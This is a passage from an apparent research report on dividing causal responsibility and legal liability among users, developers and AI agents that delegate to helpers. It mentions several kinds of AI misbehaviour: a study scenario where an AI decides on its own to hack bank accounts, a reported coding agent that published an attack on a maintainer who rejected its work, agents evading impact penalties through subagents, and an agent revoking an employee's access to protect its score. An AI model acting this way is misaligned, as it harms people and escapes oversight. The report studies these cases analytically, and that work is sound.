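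In Study 1, a user named Henry Brown asked an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decided on its own to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the loss, and 78 and 45 for blame. They rated the likelihood of the loss at 16 without the AI and 38 without Brown, so they apparently didn't think the hack depended entirely on his request. If we read these ratings as percentages and treat the actual loss as certain, removing the AI lowers the chance of a loss by 84 points and removing Brown lowers it by 62. That explains some of the difference in the causal ratings but not all of it.

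In Study 2, about 160 people each read one of three stories. When Brown explicitly told the AI to break into the accounts, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI (82 against 62) and blamed him far more (87 against 47). They rated the AI higher on both when he made only a vague request and when the AI also chose the goal of getting money, with similar ratings in those two stories.

People's judgments differ most clearly from the formal scores in the story with the explicit order. Participants thought the loss was about equally unlikely without Brown (24) and without the AI (22). This matches the formula, in which each made the same difference, but participants still judged Brown much more responsible.

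Study 3, with another 160 people, reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Study 5, also with 160 people, kept Brown as the user but split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The table gives the average ratings from Studies 2, 3 and 5. The formal degree is 1 for both parties in every row.

| Instruction | Who instructed whom | Cause: instructor / executor | Blame: instructor / executor |
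|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the accounts | User instructed AI | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 |
| Hack the accounts | AI instructed user | 56 / 84 | 57 / 87 |
| Hack the accounts | Language model directed tool | 52 / 57 | 48 / 50 |
| Make money quickly | User instructed AI | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 |
| Make money quickly | AI instructed user | 27 / 93 | 26 / 94 |
| Make money quickly | Language model directed tool | 69 / 78 | 70 / 79 |

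An AI that carried out an explicit order to hack the accounts got 47 for blame, and a human who did the same got 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions.

The language model and the tool are the closest match to an orchestrator and its helper. After the explicit order, participants rated the two about equally, in line with the formula's scores, and gave Brown 89 for cause and 93 for blame. After the vague request, they rated the tool about 10 points above the language model on both measures.

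Study 4 added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer released the system even though its own tests had shown that the system could attack banks. Participants gave Brown, who had ordered the hack, 86 for cause, the developer 78 and the AI 54. They put the likelihood of the loss at 59 without Brown and 24 without the AI. They therefore considered Brown the most responsible party despite also considering Brown the least necessary, which is hard to reconcile with any measure that uses only counterfactuals. In the other version, Brown made the vague request and the developer had skipped proper testing. Participants gave the developer 82 for cause, the AI 73 and Brown 38.

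All five studies use the same story, in which the hacking is intentional. The helper in the storage example makes an honest mistake, so people might judge it quite differently. The studies also include no redundant actions, so they test the formal scores only where the degree of responsibility is 1.

### Language models as judges

An auditor with thousands of accidents to score might ask a language model how people would judge them. The models that read failure logs for Du and Chen did badly. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested judgment on short stories, which are much easier to follow than logs. They gave 32 language models 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. For each question, the model had to choose whether one person in the story deserved no, low, medium or high responsibility or blame. Some stories followed scenarios from psychology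 research and others came from conflicts that people had described on Reddit. Two psychologists answered the questions independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the psychologists agreed.

Grok-4.3, the best model overall, agreed with the psychologists 58% of the time. Always giving the most common answer to the responsibility questions would have matched theirs about 41% of the time. Grok-4.3 did better at ranking the people in a story, with a rank correlation of 0.63 with the psychologists (1 would mean identical rankings). Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary cases, because the test left out the questions that divided the experts. On the other hand, several of the models were small versions, and among the open-source models the larger ones agreed more with the psychologists.

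The models did much worse on stories about giving orders. In one, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows and chooses that building, and the soldier who carries out the order knows too. The injuries depend on what all three people did, so each has degree of responsibility 1. If we use their actual beliefs, the degree of blame is about 0 for the general and about 1 for each of the other two.

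Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.32 on stories with a chain of command, 0.23 on stories where one person supervised another, and 0.67 on stories with neither. No model got above 0.34 on either of the first two kinds. The supervision stories have only two people to rank, so a single reversal turns complete agreement into complete disagreement. That can't explain the low correlations on chains of command, which have three people, like the stories with neither relationship. A fixed rule that received the correct values for intention, knowledge, control and duty also did badly, scoring 0.16 on chains of command and −0.25 on supervision, so the problem is not just that language models misread the stories.

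Yu and colleagues also found directions in the internal activity of five small models that corresponded to five factors, including intention and duty. They pushed the activity along each direction to see whether the models' judgments changed as psychological theory predicts. Intention and duty had the most consistent effects. Whether the person could have prevented the harm had the least consistent effect, although it is the factor closest to what the degree of responsibility measures. The judgments of a model like these might therefore depend more on what an orchestrator meant to do than on whether withholding the order would have saved the records.

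### Does the formula leave something out, or are people biased?

One explanation for the mismatch is that the degree of responsibility leaves out things that people are right to consider, and foresight is the clearest candidate. In Study 2, when Brown ordered the hack, participants rated him 81 for foresight and 87 for blame, and the AI 52 and 47. When he made the vague request, they rated him 42 and 50, and the AI 69 and 74. The degree of blame would probably match these ratings much better. But participants answered both questions about the same party, so someone who already blamed Brown may have decided that he should have seen the loss coming.

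Foresight doesn't fully explain how much people blame each party. In Study 4, when the developer had skipped proper testing, participants blamed it more than the AI (82 against 68), even though they thought the two could have foreseen the loss about equally well (62 and 61). This is probably because the developer had neglected a duty, which Du and Chen's separate check for broken rules would detect.

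The other explanation is that people are biased toward whoever acted last. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Cheung and colleagues, in which people judged chains of two humans and generally saw the one who carried out the act as the cause. The higher ratings for the tool than for the language model fit this pattern. But when Brown explicitly ordered the hack, participants held him more responsible, even though he was further from the harm. Carro and Lagnado also cite Reuter and colleagues, who found in 2014 that closeness to the harm hardly matters if the earlier person broke a norm and the later one didn't.

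*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) adds evidence against the idea that people simply blame whoever acted last. People usually blame someone for an action when its outcome is bad but don't praise them for the same action when its outcome is good. The paper found this asymmetry for people who made a decision but not for people who carried it out, and concluded that observers judge those who carry out decisions less in moral terms. If people think of helpers in this way, they will direct their moral judgment at the orchestrator rather than the helper.

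A preference for blaming humans explains more of the results. If the AI that obeyed Brown could have refused the order as easily as a person, participants were excusing it for being a machine, and the preference is a bias. If it couldn't have refused, its low rating reflects a real difference in control.

One result looks more clearly like a mistake in people's judgments. Carro and Lagnado report that splitting the AI into a language model and a tool lowered Brown's ratings for the same vague request, from 51 to 25 for cause and from 50 to 28 for blame. Their baseline is Study 2, where the story also said that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. Study 1 is a fairer baseline because it leaves out the campaign, but his ratings still fall, from 42 to 25 for cause and from 45 to 28 for blame. Different people took part in each study, which could account for some of the fall. The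 rest is hard to defend, since Brown did the same thing and only the description of the machine changed. The degree of responsibility stays at 1 when we add a link to the chain, so here the formula seems more reliable than people's ratings. If we relied on those ratings, a lawyer could reduce a user's blame just by describing the AI system in more detail.

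## Whether the scores can replace the scope-of-employment test

When a worker injures a stranger, a court decides whether the employer is liable by asking whether the worker was acting within the scope of employment, not by grading anyone's responsibility from 0 to 1. If the worker was, the employer owes the victim all of the damages. Otherwise, it owes nothing on this ground. The same question could arise in the storage example if the lost customer records had belonged to another firm and courts came to treat helpers as workers.

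### What courts ask, and why

The standard American statement of the test is section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 2006. An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing work the employer assigned or engaging in conduct under the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope if it belongs to an "independent course of conduct" that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

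Liability under this rule is strict, so the employer pays even if it chose, trained and supervised the worker with perfect care. The victim can also sue the employer for careless hiring or supervision, but that separate claim requires proof of fault. The worker stays personally liable either way.

Courts apply the test case by case. They used to rely more on when and where the act happened, but those facts help less now that many people work from home at all hours. According to Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, courts now mainly ask whether the worker was trying, at least in part, to serve the employer. Lawyers call this the motive test, and most American courts use it.

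Legal writers disagree about why employers should pay at all. One explanation comes from agency law, which treats the employee as an extension of the employer. That works well when the employer ordered the harmful act, but badly when the employer forbade it. Another is that accidents are a cost of doing business. The California Supreme Court took this view in 1946 when it made an employer pay for a worker who threw a hammer at someone after an argument on a building site. Critics reply that knife wounds are a cost of selling knives, yet knife sellers don't have to pay for all of them. Geistfeld's own explanation is that an employer creates risks by setting up and controlling an employment relationship, and should answer for the foreseeable ones. In 1916, Baty reviewed nine justifications and concluded that the real reason was that employers have the money to pay.

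These explanations would lead to different decisions in borderline cases, so anyone replacing the test with a formula has to choose which one the formula should follow.

### Two drivers

Suppose two companies each hire a driver and give him a van. The first driver looks at his phone while delivering parcels and hits a pedestrian. The second does the same while driving the van to a friend's house on his day off. Neither driver owns a car, so neither would have been on the road without the job.

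We can use one model for both cases:

- E is 1 if the company hires the driver and gives him the van.
- R is 1 if he takes the van out, and R = E.
- U is 1 if he looks at his phone at the wrong moment.
- I is 1 if the pedestrian is injured, and I = R and U.

This is the one-helper storage example with the hiring in place of the order and the glance at the phone in place of the misreading. Suppose each company knew its driver would make such a trip and estimated the chance of an injury on it at 1 in 10,000.

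| | Delivery | Private trip |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hiring a cause of the injury? | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility of the hiring | 1 | 1 |
| Company's degree of blame | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Company's Shapley share (driver has the rest) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What the company owes under the scope test | All the damages | Nothing |

Any formula that uses only the equations, the context and the probabilities will give the two cases the same score, because these inputs are identical in both. The law distinguishes the cases by how the act relates to the job, which the model does not represent. The earlier poison and antidote example raised the same difficulty, because two stories with the same equations seemed to need different verdicts.

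The scores also fail on the delivery alone. If the pedestrian's injury cost $1 million and the court multiplied that by the company's degree of blame, the pedestrian would get $100. Degree of blame fits the separate claim for careless hiring better, which does depend on what the company knew. The degree of responsibility would make the company pay for both trips.

Some philosophical work on vicarious responsibility has a similar gap. *Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility* (Vacek and Pascucci, 2022) defines the notion in terms of other normative concepts, with the aim of expressing it in a formal language. It emphasizes that the responsible party voluntarily entered into a relation with someone who helped cause a prohibited state of affairs. Both companies chose to hire their drivers, and both drivers caused an injury, so to decide the two cases we would still need to know which of a worker's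 acts the relation covers.

Four additions to the model can distinguish the drivers. Each captures part of what courts do and requires someone to settle a disputed point before the calculation starts.

### Counting only harm that comes through the assigned task

The most direct fix is to replace R with two variables. A is 1 if the driver is out on a delivery, and B is 1 if he is out on an errand of his own, with I = (A or B) and U. To measure how much of the hiring's effect runs through A, we set A to 0, its value if the company had never hired him, and leave B as it was. On the delivery, this prevents the injury, so the company's degree of responsibility is 1. On the private trip, A was already 0, so nothing changes and the company's degree is 0.

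This captures the part of section 7.07 about assigned work. But someone has to decide the value of A, and cases that reach appeal courts are usually entirely about that decision. In *Christensen v. Swenson* (1994), a security guard at a steel plant crashed while driving to a nearby café for lunch during her shift. The Utah Supreme Court held that reasonable people could differ about whether she was within the scope of her employment. Her managers had admitted that breaks benefit the employer too, and the breaks were so short that a quick trip kept her at her post for longer. In 2022, the Texas Supreme Court held that an oilfield worker was outside the scope when he crashed on his way to a remote site after picking up food and water for his shift. In either case, a modeler who enters A = 1 or A = 0 has already decided the scope question, as with the log field that read "root cause: helper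 1".

The description of the task matters just as much. The careless driver was doing his task if it was "deliver parcels", but not if it was "deliver parcels without looking at your phone". Geistfeld imagines an employer that orders its staff not to commit any torts. He also quotes the legal scholar Daniel Harris, who warns that if employers paid only for authorized wrongs, corporations would answer only for "what they officially meant to do". A company could easily do the same with its helpers by adding "and delete nothing else" to every order. Deleting the customer records would then never be part of an assigned task.

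Courts avoid this by counting a forbidden act as part of the job if it was a bad way of doing the job. A modeler can adopt the same rule, but then has to decide how badly a helper can do a task and still be doing it. A helper that deletes the folder next to the right one is clearly still cleaning up. The answer is less clear for a helper that can't free enough space and cancels the company's cloud account to stop the warnings.

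### Adding the worker's intention

The formal tests of intention from earlier in the report can represent the other part of section 7.07, which excludes acts that the worker doesn't mean to serve the employer. We ask whether the driver would still have made the trip if the company's purposes were certain to be met without it. The first driver would have stayed at home if the parcels were sure to arrive anyway, so he was trying to serve the company. The second would still have gone to see his friend, so he didn't make the trip to serve the company.

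Whether the guard who drove to the café was trying to serve her employer depends on which alternatives the modeler includes. If the only alternative was going without lunch, she wasn't, because she was hungry and would have gone to the café even with someone else covering her post. But suppose the alternatives include a better café farther away, and she would have chosen it if her post had been covered. Then she picked the nearby café partly for her employer's sake, which is enough under section 7.07. The Utah court's reasoning about short breaks is close to this second version.

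We also have to decide what counts as a purpose of the employer. One experiment that Geistfeld cites found that making people happier raised their productivity by 10–12%. If a happy workforce is one of the employer's purposes, a visit to a friend might serve it. The Texas court said that almost anything a worker does for personal needs benefits the employer indirectly. Courts have sometimes interpreted the employer's purposes very broadly. Judge Learned Hand thought that a drunken boatswain who hit a sailor in his bunk, told him to get to work and went on fighting might have believed he was acting in the ship's interest.

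For helpers, the employer's purpose can be read in two ways. Suppose an orchestrator's instructions are to maximize free disk space, and a helper deletes the customer records, knowing what they are, because they take up a lot of room. The helper serves the objective the company wrote down but damages the interest that objective was supposed to represent. The result of a test of intention therefore depends on which of the two the modeler enters as the company's purpose.

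Even a perfect measure of intention would reproduce only the motive test, which some courts and most of the scholars Geistfeld discusses think is wrong. The test's best-known failure is that people sexually assaulted by a worker can almost never recover damages from the employer, even when the job gave the attacker power over them.

### Comparing the risk with a baseline outside the job

Geistfeld would deal with those cases by asking whether the job raised the risk of the harm above its level in the outside world. He keeps motive as a sufficient condition, because an employer can foresee that people who are trying to do their jobs will sometimes be careless or overzealous. The comparison applies when a worker acted for purely personal reasons. As a formula, it would be:

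excess risk = chance of the harm with the job − chance of the same kind of harm outside it

The private trip scores 0 if people who drive to visit friends injure somebody on 1 trip in 10,000, the same rate as the driver in the van.

Unlike the degree of responsibility, this comparison deals well with coincidences. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding railcar and injured a man. At a proper speed the car would have been somewhere else, so the speed was a cause of the injury with degree 1. But speeding doesn't make a tree more likely to land on a railcar, and the court didn't hold the speed against the injured man.

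It also accounts for the most famous departure from the motive test, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A sailor came back drunk from shore leave and turned some wheels on the wall of a floating drydock, which partly sank along with his ship. He wasn't trying to serve the Coast Guard, but Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable. Friendly added that the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he was drinking, or had met his wife's lover on the drydock and shot him. Geistfeld's explanation is that long periods at sea make drunken damage to a drydock more likely, whereas a jealous husband might shoot a rival anywhere.

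He explains the guard's crash in the same way. Her short breaks gave her a reason to hurry, so the job may have made her drive more dangerously than she would have on an ordinary errand. Suppose the chance of a crash was 1 in 10,000 for an ordinary lunch trip and 3 in 10,000 for a rushed one. The excess risk is 2 in 10,000, so two out of three crashes on rushed trips wouldn't have happened without the rush. Nobody can tell whether hers was one of the two. A court would make the employer pay for the whole injury or none of it, so the modeler also needs a threshold. Geistfeld uses the legal scholar Martha Chamallas's version, which requires that the employer "materially" increase the risk and leaves the court to decide how much is material.

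The choice of baseline is an even bigger problem, and it affects the simple cases too. The driver who visited his friend didn't own a car and would have taken the bus if he didn't have the job. Compared with that baseline, the van raised his chance of hitting a pedestrian from 0 to 1 in 10,000, exactly as the delivery did. To get the legal answer, we have to compare him with ordinary motorists. But if we also compare the delivery driver with ordinary motorists, and he is safer than they are, his excess risk is negative and the company owes nothing for his carelessness. Geistfeld avoids this result because the delivery driver's motive already brings him within the scope of employment, but a program that used only the baseline would get it wrong.

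Courts use judgment to choose baselines. In *Waters v. New York City Housing Authority* (1987), an attacker dragged a woman off the street into a public-housing building with a broken security system. The court upheld the dismissal of her claim, partly because criminals can find plenty of other secluded places in the city. Geistfeld thinks a similar comparison would favor the patient in *Burton v. Chen* (2023). She said that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her pain medication. The Utah Supreme Court ruled for his employer because such acts weren't the kind of work it employed him to do. But few people outside a pain clinic have that kind of power over someone who depends on a drug.

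It isn't clear what "outside the job" would mean for a helper. A helper that exists only to clean disks does nothing else, so its baseline risk is 0 and everything it does falls within the scope of employment. We could use a human clerk as the baseline instead. Suppose a clerk would lose the records in 2% of clean-ups and the helper loses them in 1%. The excess risk is then negative, and the company escapes liability for a mistake it would have had to pay for if the clerk had made it.

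### Ranking some contingencies as abnormal

Halpern and Hitchcock's normality rankings can represent how far a worker strayed from the job. Courts distinguish a detour, a small deviation that leaves the worker within the scope of employment, from a frolic, a departure so large that the employer is no longer liable.

Suppose a careless moment adds 1 to a world's rank, a short detour adds 1, and a private outing adds 3, while hiring and not hiring are equally normal. As in the earlier sabotage example, we compare the witnesses for different causes, and the cause with the more normal witness is the better cause.

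On the delivery, the witness for the hiring is a world with no job, in which the driver would still have been careless, and it has rank 1. The witness for his carelessness has rank 0, so his carelessness is a slightly better cause than the hiring. On the private trip, the witness for the hiring has rank 4, because the driver would still have been both careless and inclined to take the van. The witness for his decision to take the van has rank 1, so that decision is a much better cause than the hiring. For a coffee stop two streets off the route, the witness for the hiring has rank 2 and the witness for the stop has rank 1, the same difference as on the delivery. A rule that an employer isn't liable when the hiring's witness ranks at least 2 higher than the witness for the worker's own decision gives the legal answer in all three cases.

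We chose the ranks and the cut-off to produce those answers. In a new case, someone has to decide how abnormal the worker's act was, which is what a judge decides in a frolic case.

It is also unclear what would make an act abnormal. The drunken sailor's conduct was quite normal if the standard is frequency, since Friendly remarked that courts had noted sailors' drinking too many times to cite, but it presumably wasn't normal under the rules of the service. Frequency gives Friendly's result there, but it gives the wrong one in *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), where the California Supreme Court held that a city could be liable for a police officer's sexual assault. The court said that such assaults are uncommon but that the risk of them comes with police work. Because the assaults are both rare and forbidden, a ranking based on either frequency or rules would make them highly abnormal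 and clear the city. The court was concerned with the power that the job gives an officer over the people he detains, which a comparison with the outside world represents better than a ranking does.

Delaware's courts have since held the state liable for an officer's assault on a person under arrest, under a theory based on the power the job conferred, but declined to extend that theory to a teacher's assault on a student. They said that a teacher's influence differs significantly from a police officer's coercion. To reproduce both decisions, a modeler would have to know how much coercion is enough for liability, and the only evidence of that is the decisions themselves.

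### When the worker is a program

Even if one of these repairs worked perfectly for human workers, courts would have to decide whether helpers are workers.

*Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) first asks what kind of thing caused the harm. The owner of a house bears the loss if a typhoon destroys it, but a person who destroys it may have to pay. Algorithms fit neither case, because they are trained artifacts that somebody can switch off. *Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (2025) asks whether vicarious liability is even the best model for AI systems that do work only people could do before.

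Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, argues that vicarious liability is a promising approach. Without it, he thinks, victims will often go uncompensated, because nobody can trace the machine's behavior back to a careless designer or user. He proposes that courts treat the machine's conduct as if it were a person's, judge it by the standard of a reasonable person, and make whoever deployed the machine pay. He calls this a legal fiction and takes no position on whether machines have intentions.

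An employee can pursue purposes of his own, but on Huberman's account a machine has none, so everything it does is an extension of its deployer's purposes. Under the motive test, a helper could therefore never leave the scope of its work. Huberman instead has the deployer pay for harm that falls within the characteristic risk of the machine's assigned task, which he calls the scope of deployment. A self-driving car's driving errors fall within it. But if a car programmed to experiment with saving energy starts its engine in a garage to recharge its battery, and the fumes kill someone, he thinks that death may fall outside. This test combines the assigned task with a comparison of risks, and it has the difficulties of both. If we describe the car's task as "transport people and manage your own battery", the death is inside the scope. Huberman says that the scope is hard to define precisely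 with so little experience of deploying such machines. He also leaves open whether the deployer is the user or the manufacturer.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, comes closest to a test that a program could run. To classify a harmful step, a court would ask four questions of the agent's log:

1. Did a human set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step, in ordinary means-to-an-end terms?
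3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation?

In the storage example, the company wanted disk space, and the order and the deletion were steps toward it. The helper had permission to delete folders, but it made an irreversible deletion without asking, so Yao's scheme classes the deletion as an unauthorized means to an authorized end. If the log had contained no chain from the objective to the harmful step, the agent would count as having substituted its own objective, which Yao compares to a frolic.

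A user's liability differs from an employer's. Yao compares someone who gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the method to someone who hires an independent contractor and is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Liability for an unauthorized means would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers without suitable limits. After a frolic, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective product. The company in the storage example might still be liable as the deployer, but if it had only rented the agents, it might owe nothing for a mistake it would have been liable for if an employee had made it.

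One of Yao's examples shows how much the second question leaves to judgment. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog. Yao thinks the case moved toward a frolic when the agent wrote the attack. But putting pressure on a maintainer is also an ugly way to get a fix accepted, and two judges reading the same log could disagree about whether that connection counts as ordinary.

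Who is liable after a frolic also matters more for agents than for people. The driver who injured a pedestrian on his private trip still owes damages himself. A helper can't pay, so a ruling that it acted outside its scope leaves the victim without compensation unless somebody else is liable. Yao assigns that liability to the developer. California's AB 316 prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense in itself, that the system acted autonomously.

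*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) is the closest in method to the structural causal models in this report. It puts people, companies and AI systems into a causal graph to trace and apportion culpability among developers, deployers and users. In its opening example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates helpers that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agent or its helpers, and the user can say that his request was general and that he could not supervise them.

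Mukherjee and Chang propose to judge each AI system by three things a court can observe. What the system optimizes stands in for intent, what it can predict stands in for foresight, and the safeguards its makers built in stand in for care. If a helper had logged a 30% chance that a folder held customer records, for instance, the company would find it hard to call the loss unforeseeable. These measures would make the inputs to a degree of blame much easier to prove. But they are evidence of fault, and an employer is liable for acts within the scope of employment even without fault. Mukherjee and Chang present their framework as a way for courts to apply existing doctrines, including vicarious liability, so a court using it would still have to decide what the agent's job covered.

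### A formula or a judge

The legal scholar Warren Seavey complained in 1949 that "scope of employment" was so elastic that a court could make it mean whatever it wished. The two lunch cases support him. A guard who hurried to a café might have been acting within the scope of his employment, but an oilfield worker who fetched supplies for a twelve-hour shift in the sun was not. Lawyers can distinguish the two cases, but the employers could hardly have predicted both results.

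A formal test would treat like cases alike if people filled in the inputs the same way. If two verdicts differed, the parties could identify the input that caused the difference and argue about it. A company could run the test in advance on thousands of planned delegations to see which ones exposed it to liability. This would help insurers, who have to set a price before an accident happens. The Restatement defends the motive test partly because it considers foreseeability tests less predictable.

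However, advance notice also helps companies that want to avoid liability. A firm that knows where the scope ends can move its riskiest work just beyond it by rewording tasks or renting agents from a company with no assets. An open-ended test discourages this because a judge can see what the firm was doing. Judges can also abandon a rule when it gives a result they can't defend. In *Bushey*, Friendly gave up the motive test because it would have treated the sailor on the drydock and Learned Hand's boatswain so differently, although a drunken sailor caused the harm in both cases. A program applying the motive test would have kept giving the same answer.

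Consistency is also less useful if the inputs are in dispute. In Du and Chen's tests, changing only the standard of duty changed most of the verdicts. A wrong baseline or a badly defined task would have a similar effect on a formal scope test, and would bias every case in the same direction. A judge who gets one lunch trip wrong affects only one guard and one employer, and an appeal court can correct the mistake.

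The logs could still narrow what a judge has to decide. If Yao's four questions have clear answers, a court could start from that result and let either side argue that the case is unusual. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if the log is missing or selective, which would give companies a reason to keep complete logs.

The scores could be more useful once a court has settled the scope of employment. An employer that has paid the victim can claim money back from the employee, and Geistfeld treats the division between them as a separate question from whether the employer was liable. Employers rarely make such claims against employees, but a company that has paid for a helper's mistake would have good reason to make one against the helper's vendor. The two firms could agree in their contract on the variables, the baseline and the rule for dividing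 the loss, and a Shapley share might then determine how much each pays. The firm whose records were lost did not sign that contract, so its claim against the company would still depend on a court's view of what the helper's job was.

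## Counting helpers' outcomes in an AI's objective

Courts and auditors assess responsibility after a loss, but a designer can include a responsibility score in an agent's objective so that the agent considers what its helpers might do before it sends an order. An objective that subtracts points only when the agent itself deletes customer records doesn't count what its helpers delete. An objective that restricts only what the agent can do has the same gap, because a helper may be able to do more.

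AI safety researchers ran into this problem with impact penalties, which subtract points when an agent changes the world, or its own power over the world, more than it should. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that an agent can get around many of these penalties by building a second agent, called a subagent, to do the work. Penalties on the agent's own power are especially weak, because the subagent's power doesn't count toward them.

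One repair would be to penalize the agent for building subagents, but a program would then need a definition of "subagent". Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, calls this "a very tricky unsolved problem" and feels that it has no solution. Another participant in the discussion replied that the penalty doesn't need the definition, only a way to detect any departure from the state the world was in before the agent built anything. But the participant agreed that building a subagent might still benefit the agent, because some penalties apply repeatedly to ordinary corrections, like turning a steering wheel to stay on the road, and the agent can avoid them by handing over the work.

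### Following effects instead of helpers

A causal score can be computed without defining "subagent". To score an order, we set its variable to 0 and recompute everything downstream. The records may be lost through a helper the orchestrator created, a script it scheduled, another company's agent, or an employee who acted on its email. In all four cases, if the records would have survived without the order, the order's degree of responsibility for the loss is 1.

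Counting helpers' outcomes works only if the causal model contains the path from the order to the loss, including any shared file that carries the instructions. It also works only for scores that don't need a list of parties, such as the degree of responsibility and the degree of blame, so it doesn't work for the Shapley value.

A simpler objective would subtract points whenever the records disappear, whoever is to blame. That covers losses caused by helpers, but it also gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. Suppose a customer asks the company to erase her data and an employee starts to do so. The agent could avoid losing points by revoking the employee's access. It would have no such reason if it lost points only for losses it caused, unless failing to prevent a loss also counts as causing it.

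### Payoff minus responsibility

Mu and Najib give each agent the following utility, which it tries to make as large as possible:

utility = expected payoff − λ × degree of responsibility

The number λ (lambda) sets how many points an agent loses for being fully responsible. The degree of responsibility is a version of the Shapley value. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

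Mu and Najib again use the example of the two cars at the snowy junction, but now each car chooses how often to brake. The first car earns 3 points for braking and 2 for not braking, and the second earns 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. In a crash, the first car loses 3 points and the second loses 1. With λ = 10, Mu and Najib conclude that the first car brakes 42% of the time and the second 62.5%. At those rates, the cars would crash half the time.

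The published calculation contains an error. It gives the first car a degree of responsibility of 0 whatever the cars do, although the same paper gives it 0.64 when neither car brakes. We can redo the calculation from the paper's own definition. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the first and second car brake. The chance of a crash, if everyone outside a group does their best to avoid one, is:

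- (1 − 0.8x₁)(1 − 0.4x₂) for a group of both cars;
- 0.6(1 − 0.8x₁) for the first car alone;
- 0.2(1 − 0.4x₂) for the second car alone;
- 0.12 for a group with no members.

Averaging over the two orders of joining gives:

first car's degree = 0.4(1 − x₁)(1.6 − 0.4x₂)

second car's degree = 0.2(1 − x₂)(1.2 − 0.8x₁)

If neither car brakes, these are 0.64 and 0.24, as before. A car that always brakes has degree 0.

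The first car always brakes, because braking earns it an extra point and lowers its crash risk and its responsibility. Given that, the second car loses 2 points by braking, but the chance of a crash falls from 0.2 to 0.12, which reduces its expected crash penalty by 0.08 points. Its degree of responsibility also falls from 0.08 to 0, which gains it another 0.08λ points. So it brakes only if 0.08λ is more than 1.92, or λ is more than 24. With λ = 10 it doesn't brake, and the cars crash 20% of the time.

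This threshold is based on the payoffs from every possible run. The paper's payoff expressions include only what the cars earn in runs that end in a crash, which would make the threshold 5. A designer who set λ from the published expressions could easily choose a value that has no effect.

Dividing responsibility also weakens the incentive to brake. Suppose the first car never brakes. If the second car doesn't brake either, it raises the chance of a crash by 0.4, but its degree of responsibility is only 0.24 because the rest is assigned to the first car. The second car therefore brakes only when λ exceeds about 6.7, whereas it would start at 4 if it were penalized for the full 0.4. A rule for splitting a repair bill has to divide the total, but an agent deciding whether to brake should be penalized for the full increase in risk from not braking.

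### The orchestrator's decision

Suppose the clean-up is worth 3 points to the orchestrator, doing nothing scores 0, and λ = 10. Each helper misreads its order with probability 0.05. We use the degree of blame instead of the Shapley value because the orchestrator has to decide before it knows whether any helper will misread its order.

If the orchestrator sends one command to ten helpers and any one deletion is enough to lose the records, the command's degree of blame is 0.40. The plan scores 3 − 10 × 0.40 = −1.0, so the orchestrator does nothing. If it sends ten separate commands, the chance of a loss is the same, but each command's degree of blame is only 0.04. If the objective uses only the largest degree of blame, the plan scores 3 − 10 × 0.04 = 2.6, and the orchestrator goes ahead. The split-command problem that distorted an auditor's report therefore also changes what the agent does.

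Adding up the ten scores gives 0.40, which fixes this case, but the sum is too high when a loss requires all ten commands. Suppose the company has ten copies of the records, the orchestrator sends a separate command to the helper on each machine, and either all the helpers misread their orders or none do. The chance of a loss is 0.05. Each command has a degree of blame of 0.05, because the records would survive without it, so the sum is 0.5, ten times the chance of a loss. With that sum, the orchestrator would refuse a job it should accept.

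The plan variable gives the right answer in both cases, since its degree of blame is the chance that the plan loses the records.

| Plan | Chance of a loss | Utility, largest single score | Utility, sum of scores | Utility, plan variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One command to one helper | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One command to ten helpers, any one enough | 0.40 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Ten separate commands, any one enough | 0.40 | 2.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
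| Ten separate commands, all needed, helpers misread together | 0.05 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 |

A plan variable also works better in an objective than in an audit. In an audit, two successive batches of commands needed two plan variables, each with a degree of 1/2. An objective is used to compare whole policies, including what the agent will do after it reads the replies to the first batch, so both batches are part of one choice.

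With these numbers, the orchestrator accepts any plan with less than a 30% chance of losing the records. It would accept six redundant helpers that misread independently (26.5%) but not seven (30.2%). It would still prefer one helper to six unless the extra helpers did useful work. The designer wanted this middle course, in which the orchestrator can still delegate but its objective penalizes the risk. The 30% limit is sensible if λ reflects what the records are worth to the company.

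### Planning to avoid responsibility

Another approach has the agent avoid plans that could make it responsible, instead of trading responsibility against payoff. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, distinguish three kinds of responsibility for an outcome:

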